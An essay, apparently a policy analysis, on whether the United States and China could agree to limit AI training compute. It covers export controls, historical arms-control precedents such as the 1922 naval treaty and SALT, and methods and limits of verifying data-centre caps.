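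Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license, because American officials see a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster. An American developer that could not build data centers at home might therefore take its chips to Malaysia. The November rule allows this, but the moratorium bill in Congress would prevent it with its own export ban.

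The rule may not last in its present form. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites both as reasons to doubt that existing law is enough. BIS now says that renting out computing capacity to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which would surprise many companies that relied on the old advice.

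The administration is also divided. BIS's announcement (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, of resisting tougher restrictions. Trump defended Lutnick and told reporters that it would be unwise to insult China just before visiting it. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he suggested in a Fox News interview that NVIDIA could sell China its Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. That would keep China a generation or two behind without capping its compute.

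The Tech Portal reported that Chinese AI developers tried to secure capacity in foreign data centers before the rule came out. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the rule and threatened countermeasures.

### Why the unit of a limit matters

A treaty that set the same limit for the United States and China could leave them nearly equal or very unequal in their capacity to train AI, depending on whether it limited power, chips or data centers.

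We assume that the United States uses GB300s, which do 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and draw 1,400 watts, while China uses H200s, the best chips it can legally buy. An H200 does 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and, by NVIDIA's specification, draws up to 700 watts. We also assume that data centers in both countries have the same overheads as the 1-GW example site and that, under a freeze, each country keeps the share of compute it had in early 2025.

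| Limit on each country | United States (operations per second) | China (operations per second) | China's compute as a share of America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW of power | 1.45 × 10²¹ | 1.17 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 290,000 chips | 1.45 × 10²¹ | 0.58 × 10²¹ | 40% |
| Freeze on construction and upgrades | 75% of world total | 15% of world total | 20% |

China does best under the power cap because an H200 is much slower than a GB300 but only a little less efficient. It would do worse with Chinese-made chips. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system used 2.3 times as much power per operation as a rack of NVIDIA's GB200s. At that ratio, equal power would give China about 43% of America's compute.

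The power cap also becomes less equal over time if only one country can get better chips. If the United States kept gaining 40% a year in efficiency by replacing its chips and China could not, China's computing power under the cap would fall from 80% of the United States' to 41% in two years. China would have little reason to sign such a treaty while the export controls remained.

The effect of a cap on chips depends on what counts as one chip. NVIDIA puts two large pieces of silicon in each GB300 and one in each H200. If inspectors counted pieces instead of finished chips, the United States could have only half as many GB300s, and China's share would rise from 40% to 80%. Manufacturers would respond to any cap on numbers by making each chip bigger.

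A freeze keeps the present ratio between the two countries, which favors whichever is ahead. The two governments could instead cap total operations per second and negotiate a ratio, as naval powers did with warships between the World Wars. Each would then need to know how fast the other's chips were.

This arithmetic does not apply to a limit that the United States adopts alone. An American cap of 1 GW per site would not restrict China, and China's surplus electricity would become more valuable as its chips improved.

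### How officials see calls to slow down

The Chinese experts in Qi's article describe American calls for restraint as a way to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry analyst, said US companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Global Times chose these experts, so the article shows how Chinese state media want to present the debate and may not reflect what China's leaders privately think. Still, a freeze that left China with a fifth of America's compute would fit Ma's description quite well.

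Chinese officials put more emphasis on access. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the debate by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In July, President Xi Jinping said unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has also acknowledged the dangers, telling Trump in November that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither Guo nor Xi offered in these statements to limit China's own compute.

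American officials mostly reject a slowdown too. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". But according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported the same day that Trump had said both he and Xi wanted regulations. Bessent wants AI companies to be accountable for what they create, but he considers the American lead the best defense against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

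Amodei tries to satisfy both sides of the American debate by proposing slower development together with stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. If the controls work, they lengthen the American lead over China and give American companies more time to be careful. But they also support the Chinese view that the plan is a form of containment, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

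### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September, shortly before Xi visited Washington, US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the official Chinese account, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Trump and Xi then agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

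Bessent described the agenda on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Bessent did not mention limits on chips, power or the pace of development. A shared record of accidents could eventually help persuade both governments that they face the same danger, but neither would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI.

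It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting would advance the dialogue, and the two leaders discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. But accounts of the summit do not mention a separate session between officials. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed AI should never take major military action unless a human is involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

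China's summary of the meeting did not mention AI chips either, although the new export rule took effect the same day. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If China takes the countermeasures it has threatened in the meantime, the two governments will have to keep their dialogue going during a dispute over the same chips that any limit on AI training would need to cover.

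## What earlier agreements between rivals achieved

The talks between Washington and Beijing have produced no limit on AI computing, but rival powers have agreed before to stop building or testing expensive weapons. The closest precedent for a freeze on data centers is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which five countries stopped building battleships, the most powerful and expensive warships of their time.

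### The race before the naval treaty

The United States, Britain and Japan had fought on the same side in the First World War, but by 1919 they were competing to build warships. Congress had authorized ten battleships and six battle cruisers, which were faster than battleships but had less armor. Japan was planning eight of each. The British Admiralty calculated that if Britain built nothing, by 1925 it would have one ship of the latest design, against twelve American and eight Japanese ones, according to Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982).

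Britain could not afford to keep up. Its government cut naval spending from £334 million in the last year of the war to £84 million by 1920. In Japan, moderates feared that an arms race would heavily burden the economy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

Americans had more money but did not much want to spend it on ships. Congress voted overwhelmingly for naval limits, which forced President Harding to call a conference, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Harding had wanted to finish the six battle cruisers.

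The prospect of talks also gave governments a reason to build warships. In 1921 Britain set aside money for four new battleships, partly to have something to bargain with.

### What the naval treaty limited

Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened the Washington Naval Conference in November 1921 by proposing to scrap 66 ships. One was the Mutsu, a Japanese battleship that schoolchildren had helped pay for, according to the historian George Herring, quoted in Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020). Hughes also proposed a ten-year halt on building battleships and battle cruisers, together called capital ships, and a ratio of 10:10:6 between the American, British and Japanese fleets.

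The final terms were close to this. The table gives the long-term tonnage limits and the first round of scrapping, both taken from the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924).

| Country | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Finished ships to scrap | Unfinished or planned ships to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 13 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 20 | 4 |
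| Japan | 315,000 | 10 | 14 |
| France | 175,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the finished ships were old, and some of the unfinished ones existed only as plans. The United States and Japan turned some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed. Japan kept the Mutsu, while the United States could finish two battleships and Britain could build two. France and Italy could start replacing old ships in 1927. Otherwise, no country could begin a capital ship until November 1931, and the 1930 London treaty extended the halt through 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

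Several other rules made the limits harder to reverse or avoid:

- Within six months, a country had to remove the guns and other fighting equipment from the ships it was scrapping. Within 18 months it had to sink them, break them up or convert them into targets.
- Countries could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship they kept but, with a few exceptions, could not give it bigger guns or thicker side armor.
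- No country could build an oversized warship for a foreign customer, or sell or give one of its own warships to another navy.
- In peacetime, no country could prepare merchant ships for conversion into warships, beyond strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

A treaty on data centers would need similar rules about new chips in old buildings, construction abroad and civilian sites that could switch to training.

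The naval treaty had no inspectors. Governments told each other when they started and finished each capital ship and how large it was. According to Hall, this was workable because warships were easy to measure and compare, hard to hide, slow to build and hard to convert to or from other uses, and because there were few naval powers.

### Why Britain and Japan accepted the ratio

Britain still had the largest fleet but accepted equality with the United States, because otherwise it would probably have come third in an arms race it could not afford. The ratio was harder for Japan to accept, because its naval planners thought they needed at least 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had made similar calculations, so they insisted on 60%, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

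Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60% over the protests of his officers. He wanted good relations with the United States and sound public finances. He also obtained a ban on new bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands, which made Japan's smaller fleet more valuable. The nearest major American base was at Pearl Harbor, about 4,000 miles from Japan, and Hall concludes that the ban assured Japan of superiority off the coast of China.

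The countries agreed to unequal fleets, but Japan, the weaker one, wanted something in return for accepting less. Based on figures for early 2025, a freeze on data centers would leave China with about a fifth of America's compute, a much worse ratio than Japan's. China would probably ask for more in return, such as an end to the chip controls.

### The move into cruisers

Cruisers were smaller ships that navies used for scouting and for attacking or protecting trade. The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have. Britain had good reason to want their number left unlimited, since it needed many cruisers to patrol its empire.

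Designers soon treated the treaty's maximum cruiser size as a target. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) complained that the treaty had created a type of ship "no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although European navies' experience in the war gave them no reason to build it. Countries felt they needed these ships because others had them and because nothing bigger was legal in that class. The article predicted that adjusting to them would raise naval spending "all along the line".

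The cruiser race led the powers to negotiate again, though it did not cancel the savings on battleships. After failing to agree in 1927, the United States, Britain and Japan limited cruisers in the 1930 London treaty. The cruiser limits in EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* add up to 323,500 tons for the United States, 339,000 for Britain and 208,850 for Japan, which is about 65% of the American total. France and Italy were not bound by these limits.

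Japan cheated on the size of its cruisers, declaring its Nachi- and Atago-class ships at 10,000 tons when they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. Foreign governments could count ships much more easily than weigh them. Similarly, satellites can show how many data centers a country has but not how fast their chips are.

Hall also finds that the treaties slowed innovation in warships. Navies ordered fewer ships, had less money for research and had to stay within the size limits. A capital ship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was therefore not radically different from one completed 15 years earlier. But the halt on battleships did not prevent the most important advances of the period, which were in aircraft, radar and methods of fighting submarines. A limit on data centers could similarly slow improvements that need large training runs while researchers kept looking for better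 algorithms.

### How the naval limits ended

Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower ratio. When Japan's government signed the London treaty in 1930, the navy and nationalist politicians joined forces against it, and the resulting crisis weakened civilian control of the armed forces. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In May 1936 Japan denied rumors that it was designing a giant battleship. Its Yamato-class battleships, at 66,000 tons, were nearly twice the old limit.

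The halt on building capital ships lasted 15 years, apart from agreed exceptions. Hall credits the treaties with preventing an expensive race between Britain and the United States, but not with ending naval rivalry overall. Disarmament was also easy in the 1920s because the naval powers had few serious disputes. Once Japan wanted to expand in China, the treaties couldn't restrain it, and for several years they may have restrained its rivals more than they restrained Japan.

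Because construction stopped for so long, British shipyards closed or switched to merchant ships, and a single company, Vickers-Armstrong, came to dominate the production of naval guns and armor. A country that stopped building data centers for ten years might likewise lose specialized builders and suppliers, and so resume more slowly than one would expect from its stockpiled chips.

### The pause in nuclear testing

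From November 1958 to September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. Like a pause in AI training, the moratorium restricted new development and left existing stocks in place.

Public pressure helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout. In ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), Alexander Akalovsky, an American who took part in the talks, recalled large demonstrations, especially in England. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides also concluded that a system to detect tests was technically feasible.

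The United States and the Soviet Union both tested nuclear weapons heavily before they paused testing in 1958. The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt that March, days after completing its most extensive series up to then, but resumed testing in the autumn. The United States ran a series from September 12 to October 30 to finish as many tests as it could. AI developers who expected a pause could likewise bring forward their largest training runs.

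The two governments never agreed on how to check for underground tests, which can be hard to tell from earthquakes. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union accepted inspections in principle in 1957 but would not say how many it would allow. It feared that inspectors would spy and discover that it had far fewer deliverable weapons than it claimed, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. A government that is keeping an agreement may therefore still not want inspections, if they could reveal some other weakness.

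Without a treaty, the pause in nuclear testing depended on statements that either government could withdraw. The United States promised to stop for one year, then extended the promise to the end of 1959. Time reported that the Soviet Union said it would not test again until somebody else did. When the American promise ran out, Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that no satisfactory agreement was in sight, and he accused Soviet experts of not taking seismic detection seriously. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. That May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

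The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. By the end of October, Soviet scientists had exploded the largest bomb in history, about 50 megatons. They could move so quickly because the moratorium had stopped only explosions, while design work and preparations continued. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on both sides to resume testing, including from Americans who wanted small nuclear weapons for the battlefield.

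In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where they were easiest to detect. It permitted underground tests, so testing moved underground and weapons development continued for almost three decades. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had angered the public, but did much less to slow the arms race. A limit on data centers could likewise satisfy voters without slowing AI.

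### Missile launchers and the warheads inside

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles, negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It froze the number of launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes) for five years. The Soviet Union had recently caught up with the United States in missiles, so both governments could accept a freeze without conceding a large lead. A companion treaty restricted missile defenses, which lowered the pressure to build more missiles to overcome them.

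The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. A missile silo took many months to build, and a submarine had to come into port. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what those satellites were meant to observe. Both countries could then check compliance without inspectors, whom the Soviet Union still refused to admit.

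The number of launchers was once a reasonable measure of how many targets a country could hit with its missiles. But engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, and the United States began deploying such missiles in 1970. The 1972 agreement did not restrict the number of warheads per missile, because American negotiators valued their country's lead in this technology and the Soviet Union did not want a ban that would leave it permanently behind.

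The United States had 1,054 silos and 656 submarine tubes, or 1,710 launchers. With one warhead on each missile, that made 1,710 warheads. By the late 1970s, 550 of the land-based missiles carried three warheads each and 496 of those on submarines carried about ten:

(550 × 3) + (496 × 10) + 664 missiles with one ≈ 7,300 warheads

The number of warheads had roughly quadrupled in less than ten years without any increase in launchers. The Soviet Union followed from the mid-1970s with larger missiles, some of which could carry ten warheads. An attacker could destroy all the warheads on one missile with one or two of its own, which gave both sides more reason to fire first in a crisis.

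After the first SALT agreement expired in 1977, the US and Soviet governments continued to observe its limits. A second SALT agreement, in 1979, limited launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, but the US Senate never approved it. President Reagan abandoned the SALT limits in 1986. The START treaty of 1991 limited warheads as well as launchers and allowed on-site inspections of missiles.

SALT negotiators capped missile launchers, which they could see and count, and the two sides shifted their competition to capabilities the negotiators couldn't see. A cap on a data center's power has the same weakness, because the owner can keep adding computing capacity by installing more efficient chips.

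### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, finds the nuclear comparison useful because training frontier models requires huge, expensive and visible infrastructure. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also points out that few companies make the equipment. Each item on one international list of nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production are done by only one to three companies.

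Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor national rules on frontier AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments could support it by agreeing to export advanced chips only to countries whose rules the agency has certified. This would give countries a reason to join, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does by offering access to civilian nuclear technology. China would have less reason to join if Chinese companies learned to make good enough chips themselves, and it might see the agreement as an extension of the export controls.

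The first argument against comparing AI limits with the 1922 naval treaty is financial. Governments paid for battleships out of taxes, so halting construction saved them money, which was a major reason the treaty was possible. Private companies pay for most AI data centers and expect to profit from them. A government that stopped construction would save little and would lose tax revenue, jobs and useful services. These losses would make an agreement harder to reach, at least until investors lost confidence in AI.

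Private ownership is a smaller obstacle. The naval treaty covered ships that private yards built for foreign navies, because governments could give those yards orders. Belfield also mentions the chemical industry, where international inspectors check civilian factories for signs of weapons production. Those inspectors can look for specific banned chemicals, but allowed and forbidden computations can run on the same chips. Inspectors under a data center treaty would therefore need to learn much more about a company's business.

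A more serious difference is that AI technology changes faster. The 1922 treaty called for a conference after about eight years to consider new technology, which was often enough for battleships. If chip efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, chips would be about 15 times as efficient after eight years, and algorithms would change as well. Negotiators would have to update a limit on AI every year or two, and each update would give a dissatisfied country another chance to leave.

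Cheating may also have greater consequences with AI than it did with warships. One secret battleship would have added about 5% to the 18 capital ships that the United States could initially keep, and its crew would have needed months of training. A secret AI project could matter far more if its models could speed up AI research. In that case, governments would want stronger evidence of compliance than they accepted in 1922. If AI improves more gradually, they could tolerate some cheating, as the naval powers did with Japan's overweight cruisers.

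Belfield acknowledges that the approach becomes less promising if algorithms improve greatly, if more compute stops producing better models, or if developers can spread training across distant sites. He also mentions that developers might be unable to get enough electricity in one place, which a limit on power could cause. If governments capped the size of each site, developers would have a strong reason to divide their training among many smaller sites, which are harder to find and count.

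## Whether rivals could check each other's data centers

Navies in the 1920s could count each other's battleships without sending inspectors. Whether the United States and China could check each other's data centers as easily depends on what they agree to limit. Each limit in this list is harder to check than the one before:

- **A freeze on construction.** Each government has to know that the other is not building new sites, which it can largely see from outside.
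- **A power cap.** Each has to know how much electricity the other's sites use. This changes from hour to hour, and a photograph gives only a rough idea of it.
- **A ban on training that allows inference.** Each has to know what the other's chips are computing. A site looks much the same from outside whether it is answering customers or training a new model.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by how much access the inspected country must grant. A government can use satellites without asking, but it needs permission to send inspectors or install equipment.

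| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Construction, cooling units, substations | Small or disguised sites; use of the chips | In use |
| Infrared images | Whether a large site is running | Small or disguised sites; use of the chips | Feasible within a year |
| Utility and permit records | Planned capacity, electricity sales | Secret or false records | In use where public |
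| Power meters | Electricity use at a known site | Unknown sites; use of the chips | Works now, with access |
| Chip-sale records | Who bought how many chips | Smuggling and resale | Partly in use |
| Inspectors | Equipment and records at a known site | Unknown sites; well-disguised work | Works now, with access |
| Network monitoring | Data moving between chips or out of the site | Unknown sites; disguised traffic | Needs development |
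| Inference-only hardware changes | That a known site cannot train | Unknown sites | Proposed |

### Finding new sites and measuring their power

Large data centers need big cooling units, which Epoch AI points out are hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate both photographs and infrared images as highly feasible with less than a year of preparation. Infrared images help because the chips run day and night, so the building may stay at nearly the same temperature. But satellites probably can't show whether a data center is for AI, and analysts may confuse it with a factory.

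Outside researchers have located only part of the world's AI compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI survey of large sites that covered 15% of frontier AI chips. Epoch AI more recently estimated its coverage at 46% of compute. The rest is not necessarily secret. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI explains that many data centers below 100 MW attract little attention but could add up to a lot of compute.

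A construction freeze would be easier to check than it looks from these figures, because both governments could first declare their existing sites and then look for new ones. Upgrades are harder to spot, since workers can carry new racks into an old building. A freeze that covers upgrades would also need inspectors or delivery records.

Outside estimates of a data center's power use are too rough to verify a power cap. Analysts can estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, but the result can vary by up to a factor of two depending on fan speed, TechSpot reported. They might estimate 500 MW or 1 GW from the same equipment. Permits and company documents narrow the range, but not enough to catch a company that exceeds its cap by 20%.

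Meters at the site would measure power use accurately enough, but they would have to cover gas turbines as well as the grid connection, and the rival government would need to know that nobody had tampered with them. State-owned companies run China's grid, so American officials would probably want their own meters instead of the utility's figures.

### Telling inference from training

Inspectors have to know where chips are before they can check what the chips compute. New chips are easier to locate because few companies can make them. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, three companies make their high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to an approved site, or stop production if tracking failed.

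Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments could trace many of the others, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Sales records can also fail when chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute and nearly as much as the 1-GW example site would hold.

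Once inspectors know where chips are, they can visit the site, install tamper-proof cameras and compare the owner's records with the site's power use and network traffic. They can also rerun some of the work the owner declared and check whether the results match. If they still have doubts, the owner can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. That would be convincing, but the owner would lose the income from serving customers.

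Network monitoring could make such shutdowns unnecessary. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while a few chips can answer a customer on their own. Inspectors could measure this traffic or limit how much data groups of chips can exchange.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes changes that would let a site run inference but not train. Two of them are:

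- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that developers could not save and use an updated model
- recomputing the model's answers to check that the site is not sending out anything else, such as secretly generated material for reinforcement learning elsewhere

The author thinks either change would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Developers might need at least a year to work around it, unless AI greatly sped up their research. But governments might also need about a year to make the changes, and all these times are guesses.

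Inspectors from a rival country need stronger tools than domestic auditors do, because a government can tamper with equipment in its own buildings. The AI Futures Project warns that if the two countries agreed to pause training before such tools were ready, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while.

### How large a hidden site could be

All the inspection methods assume that inspectors know about the site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find undisguised data centers down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size is unusual because it has large cooling equipment beside a building of only about 2,000 square meters. A 1-MW site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket.

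The 10-MW figure depends on one open study, in which a program searched satellite images for data centers. The program recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, especially if they combine images with electricity records and informants.

The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a recent frontier model. The times are based on the assumption that each H100 runs at a third of its peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

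| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | How easily satellites find it if nobody disguises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 48 years | Almost impossible; it fits in a 12-meter container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 5 years | Difficult |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 6 months | Usually possible |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 17 days | Easy |

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think it would be difficult to conceal one at the upper end. A country would be more likely to build underground or disguise a site as a factory than to put it under the sea, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

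A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pose little threat to a rival that was still racing, since Colossus 2 has more than 100 times as much compute. If experiments took three-quarters of the hidden site's compute, the whole project would take about two years instead of six months. But during a long pause, even a slow project could overtake everyone who kept the agreement.

### Training spread over many sites

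A country could also divide a training run among several data centers. Each center trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the centers combine their results from time to time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer methods often reduce the communication needed by as much as a factor of 500. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, as Google did with Gemini 1.5. Startups have trained much smaller models over ordinary internet connections, but these performed worse than similar-sized models trained in the usual way.

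Spreading the work across many sites makes each site smaller but does not reduce the number of chips the project needs. Kryś and colleagues expect the leading developers to keep needing vast amounts of compute. To match the 1-GW example, a country would need 73 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each. It would have to find chips, power and staff for all of them, and finding one site could lead investigators to others.

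The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that a secret training operation spread across several sites would very probably be discovered. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* points out that so few companies own large amounts of compute that governments could monitor them fairly easily. Both arguments are convincing for a project that needs dozens of sites but weaker for one that needs only two or three, and better algorithms could let a project that small train dangerous models.

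### How governments could lose the ability to impose limits

*The Closing Window*, by MIRI's Peter Barnett, examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. It assumes they would ban training above a set number of operations, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips and restrict research that could weaken the ban. It also assumes training a dangerous model takes far more chips than running it.

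More efficient training algorithms would gradually undermine this system. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed threefold each year, 16 chips could train the same model in the same time after about eight years. At sixtyfold a year, the highest estimate in the paper, reaching that point would take just over two years. Both timelines assume that the gains also apply to small clusters. Many past improvements helped mainly at large scale, so the number of chips needed might fall more slowly.

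Smuggled and stockpiled chips are another problem. Smuggling leaves few records, and a government that expects a ban might stockpile chips while it still can. As more countries and small companies buy chips, the number outside large data centers grows, even if most of the world's compute stays in a few places. Barnett recommends building location reporting into new chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing capacity instead of buying chips.

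State projects may be the hardest to check because governments may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into military data centers or classified research programs. Even a government with no secret AI project would therefore have trouble proving that it had none. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but he doubts that today's leaders would do the same unless they feared a catastrophe.

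A training ban comes too late once a developer has trained a dangerous model. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. So inspectors would also have to monitor inference, including on small groups of chips.

Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges five almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. He considers countries' refusal of inspections reversible, because their leaders could change their minds. He argues for acting early because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to say how much is worth giving up to do so.

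### Checking research as well as computing

If better algorithms can defeat a limit on compute, a lasting agreement may have to restrict research as well. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such a restriction. He assumes an agreement like MIRI's draft treaty. For the methods that monitor chips, he also assumes that governments have already located most of the world's AI chips. He leaves open which research to ban.

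Research is harder to detect than training because many experiments are small. Scher cites an earlier study that found developers could have created about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas need larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. One model is an American program for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also interview AI researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI.

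Inspectors could also review the code for large training runs on monitored chips. If a secret research group used a large legal data center to train its final model, an unfamiliar method in the code could reveal its work. The review would not catch a group with enough hidden chips for both the research and the training.

Governments could soon start using whistleblower programs, interviews and signed statements from employees, while most ways to monitor chips still need substantial development. Even strong inspection rights may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no member has ever done so.

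Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it may not apply to a government that runs its own project. If AI could do the research, such a government would also need fewer human experts, leaving fewer people who might report the project. Monitoring researchers is also risky, because governments could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

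### MIRI's draft treaty

Barnett and Scher build on the draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of what a recent frontier model needs, and monitor training above 10²². People could keep using existing models.

The treaty would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in one place outside monitored data centers. Sixteen H100s would need about three years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and countries could respond to violations with measures such as sanctions and visa bans.

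The main difficulty is that satellites can't find every data center the treaty forbids. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is 625 times the size the treaty allows and could reach the training limit in less than two days. The treaty therefore depends mainly on tracking chips and on people who report violations. Tracking would probably work well for new chips, but the two governments would have to accept some uncertainty about old ones.

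### Plan A and the threat to destroy compute

The AI Futures Project proposes a different agreement in *AI 2040*, a scenario also known as Plan A. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries first declare their compute and pause all new training, probably with checks that the compute is used only for inference. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models. This openness makes secret work on legal chips less rewarding and easier to notice. However, a hidden project could also use the published algorithms. MIRI's treaty, by contrast, is meant to prevent such algorithms from being developed.

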